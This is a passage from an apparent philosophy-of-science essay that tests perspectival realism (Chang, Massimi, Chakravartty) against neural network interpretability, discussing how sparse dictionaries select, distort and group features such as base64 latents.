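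On Chang's theory, a statement is true in given circumstances if a coherent activity needs it or needs people to believe it. An activity is coherent if its operations fit together in a way that helps to achieve its aims. Nature limits which activities succeed, and so limits which statements are true. *Activist realism revisited* objects that Chang's account still weakens reality's role in making such activities possible or constraining them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the metaphor of perspective explains little if nobody can say what the world contributes and what people contribute.

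The analogy with shadows works better for networks than for the universe, because researchers have access to the object itself: they all agree about the weights and activations. Chang could reply that "weight" and "activation" are also concepts, but all sides share them, so they provide the common starting point that Chang thinks is missing elsewhere. The case for deep perspectivism is stronger for the word "represents", because two researchers with all the same numbers could disagree about what it takes for a network to represent something.

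Chang's theory of truth does not obviously make both base64 counts true either. Someone can survey a model with the narrow dictionary, or remove the digit latent from the wider one, without believing that the network has exactly one base64 feature or exactly three. If neither activity needs a belief about the total, Chang's theory gives no reason to call either count true. Ordinary realists would reject Chang's kind of perspectivism, but it cannot be used to defend the four theses because it gives up the independence thesis. A perspectival realist who defends all four needs something other than Chang's theory of truth to make the view perspectival.

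### Which features researchers select

Every dictionary favours some features over others. The training text determines which features are common, and the width limits how many latents can capture them. An ordinary realist can easily accept this. Chakravartty points out that witnesses swear to tell both the truth and the whole truth because they could tell the truth without telling all of it, and he quotes Peter Lipton's remark that "Completeness and objectivity are orthogonal".

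Giere replied that the things a model leaves out may be causally connected to the things it includes. Chakravartty answers that there can still be facts about how the included things behave when the others are absent. But some instruments distort as well as omit. A narrow dictionary distorts when its latents pick up parts of features that the dictionary has no room for. Ordinary realists can accept this too, as long as they treat the distortion as error or include the dictionary's width among the conditions.

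Researchers could test whether a narrow dictionary selects features or distorts them by matching its latents with latents in wider dictionaries and comparing the effects of removing each latent in a pair. If the effects were about the same, the narrow dictionary would only have selected some of the features. If they differed, and the wider dictionary's latent had the more specific effect, the narrow width would probably have distorted the feature.

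*Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation* offers a more ambitious account of selection. One of its two versions of perspectival realism, called relevance perspectivism, lets a community's norms determine what each model is about and how it sorts the world, while the world determines whether the model is accurate. As a first approximation, the paper defines the truth of a theory $Th$ as

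$$\forall (C, T)\;\, \forall M \in Th:\;\, \mathrm{Relevant}(C, T, M) \rightarrow \mathrm{Accurate}(C, T, M)$$

where $C$ is a context of use, $T$ is a target and $M$ is one of the theory's models. In words, the theory is true if every model that is relevant to a target in some context is accurate about it. If nobody treats the narrow dictionary as relevant to counting features, its single base64 latent cannot make the theory false.

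Because of the arrow, a community could also abuse this freedom. An "if... then" statement of this kind is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the fewer models a community counts as relevant, the easier it is for the theory to be true. If the community counted no models as relevant, the theory would be true whatever the network was like. A realist can therefore accept relevance perspectivism only if researchers decide what a dictionary is relevant to before they see where it fails.

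### How researchers justify claims

Massimi holds that justification depends on perspective but truth does not. *Perspectival Realism and Norms of Scientific Representation* casts doubt on whether this is an alternative to standard realism, notably because a justified claim need not be true. Realists already accept that people with different evidence, such as someone who has studied only a narrow dictionary and someone who has studied only neurons, can be justified in believing different things.

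It would be more troubling if two groups had all the same evidence and still disagreed because of standards that neither could justify to the other. The dispute over how to match algorithms with networks comes close to this. Someone who allows complicated maps between them and someone who allows only linear maps could disagree about whether the same network matches a given algorithm.

An ordinary realist would call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not decide between the claims, and would look for a test that both sides accept. Sutter and colleagues had such a test, which was to try a map on sentences with new names. If tests like this keep leading researchers to agree, the differences in their standards are shallow. If the disagreement survived every shared test, Massimi's claim about justification would become much more interesting, but this would still not make truth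 depend on perspective.

Potochnik wonders whether the communities in Massimi's examples already share part of a perspective. If they do, what they share may matter more to their knowledge than their differences do. For example, researchers who study neurons and researchers who train dictionaries would struggle to tell whether they agreed if they did not both trust interventions.

### How researchers group latents into kinds

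Suppose two dictionaries each have a latent for base64 digits, and the two latents are active on the same tokens but point in different directions, as the theory of Peng and colleagues allows. As with heavy water, whether they count as the same feature depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect digits can treat them as one, while someone who wants to remove a feature from the network should treat them as two, because removing one may not have the same effect as removing the other.

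Ordinary realists can accept this too. Middlebury's *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, a set of course notes on a 2017 book by Chakravartty, describes pluralism about packaging, the view that the same things can be grouped in several ways and that the right grouping depends on what one wants to explain or predict. Some pluralists think that only the ungrouped things are real and that the groups are convenient. Others think that every group is real, in which case different groupings are about different things. Neither version makes anything true only relative to a perspective.

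Some realists would still object. Panagiotatou and Psillos say that Massimi blurs the line between what there is and what people think there is, whereas a typical realist explains kinds by objective features of the world, such as real similarities between things. Researchers can look for such similarities directly in a network. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the directions of two latents in a proposed group, they can check whether $F(x + a\,d_1)$ and $F(x + a\,d_2)$ are close over many inputs. If so, later layers respond similarly to the two directions, and the grouping does not depend only on the researchers.

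A network may also contain several groupings that cut across one another. A question about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel belong in different groups when sorted by subject, but in the same group when sorted by their effect on the neuron that adds the name "John". A realist can accept both groupings by saying what each is for. Only the choice of which grouping to focus on would then depend on the researcher.

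Massimi also makes the stronger claim that communities help to make kinds. That claim would gain support if researchers kept finding a grouping useful even though no part of the network processed its members in the same way. "Feature" may be such a grouping, since researchers apply the word to things that play quite different roles in a network.
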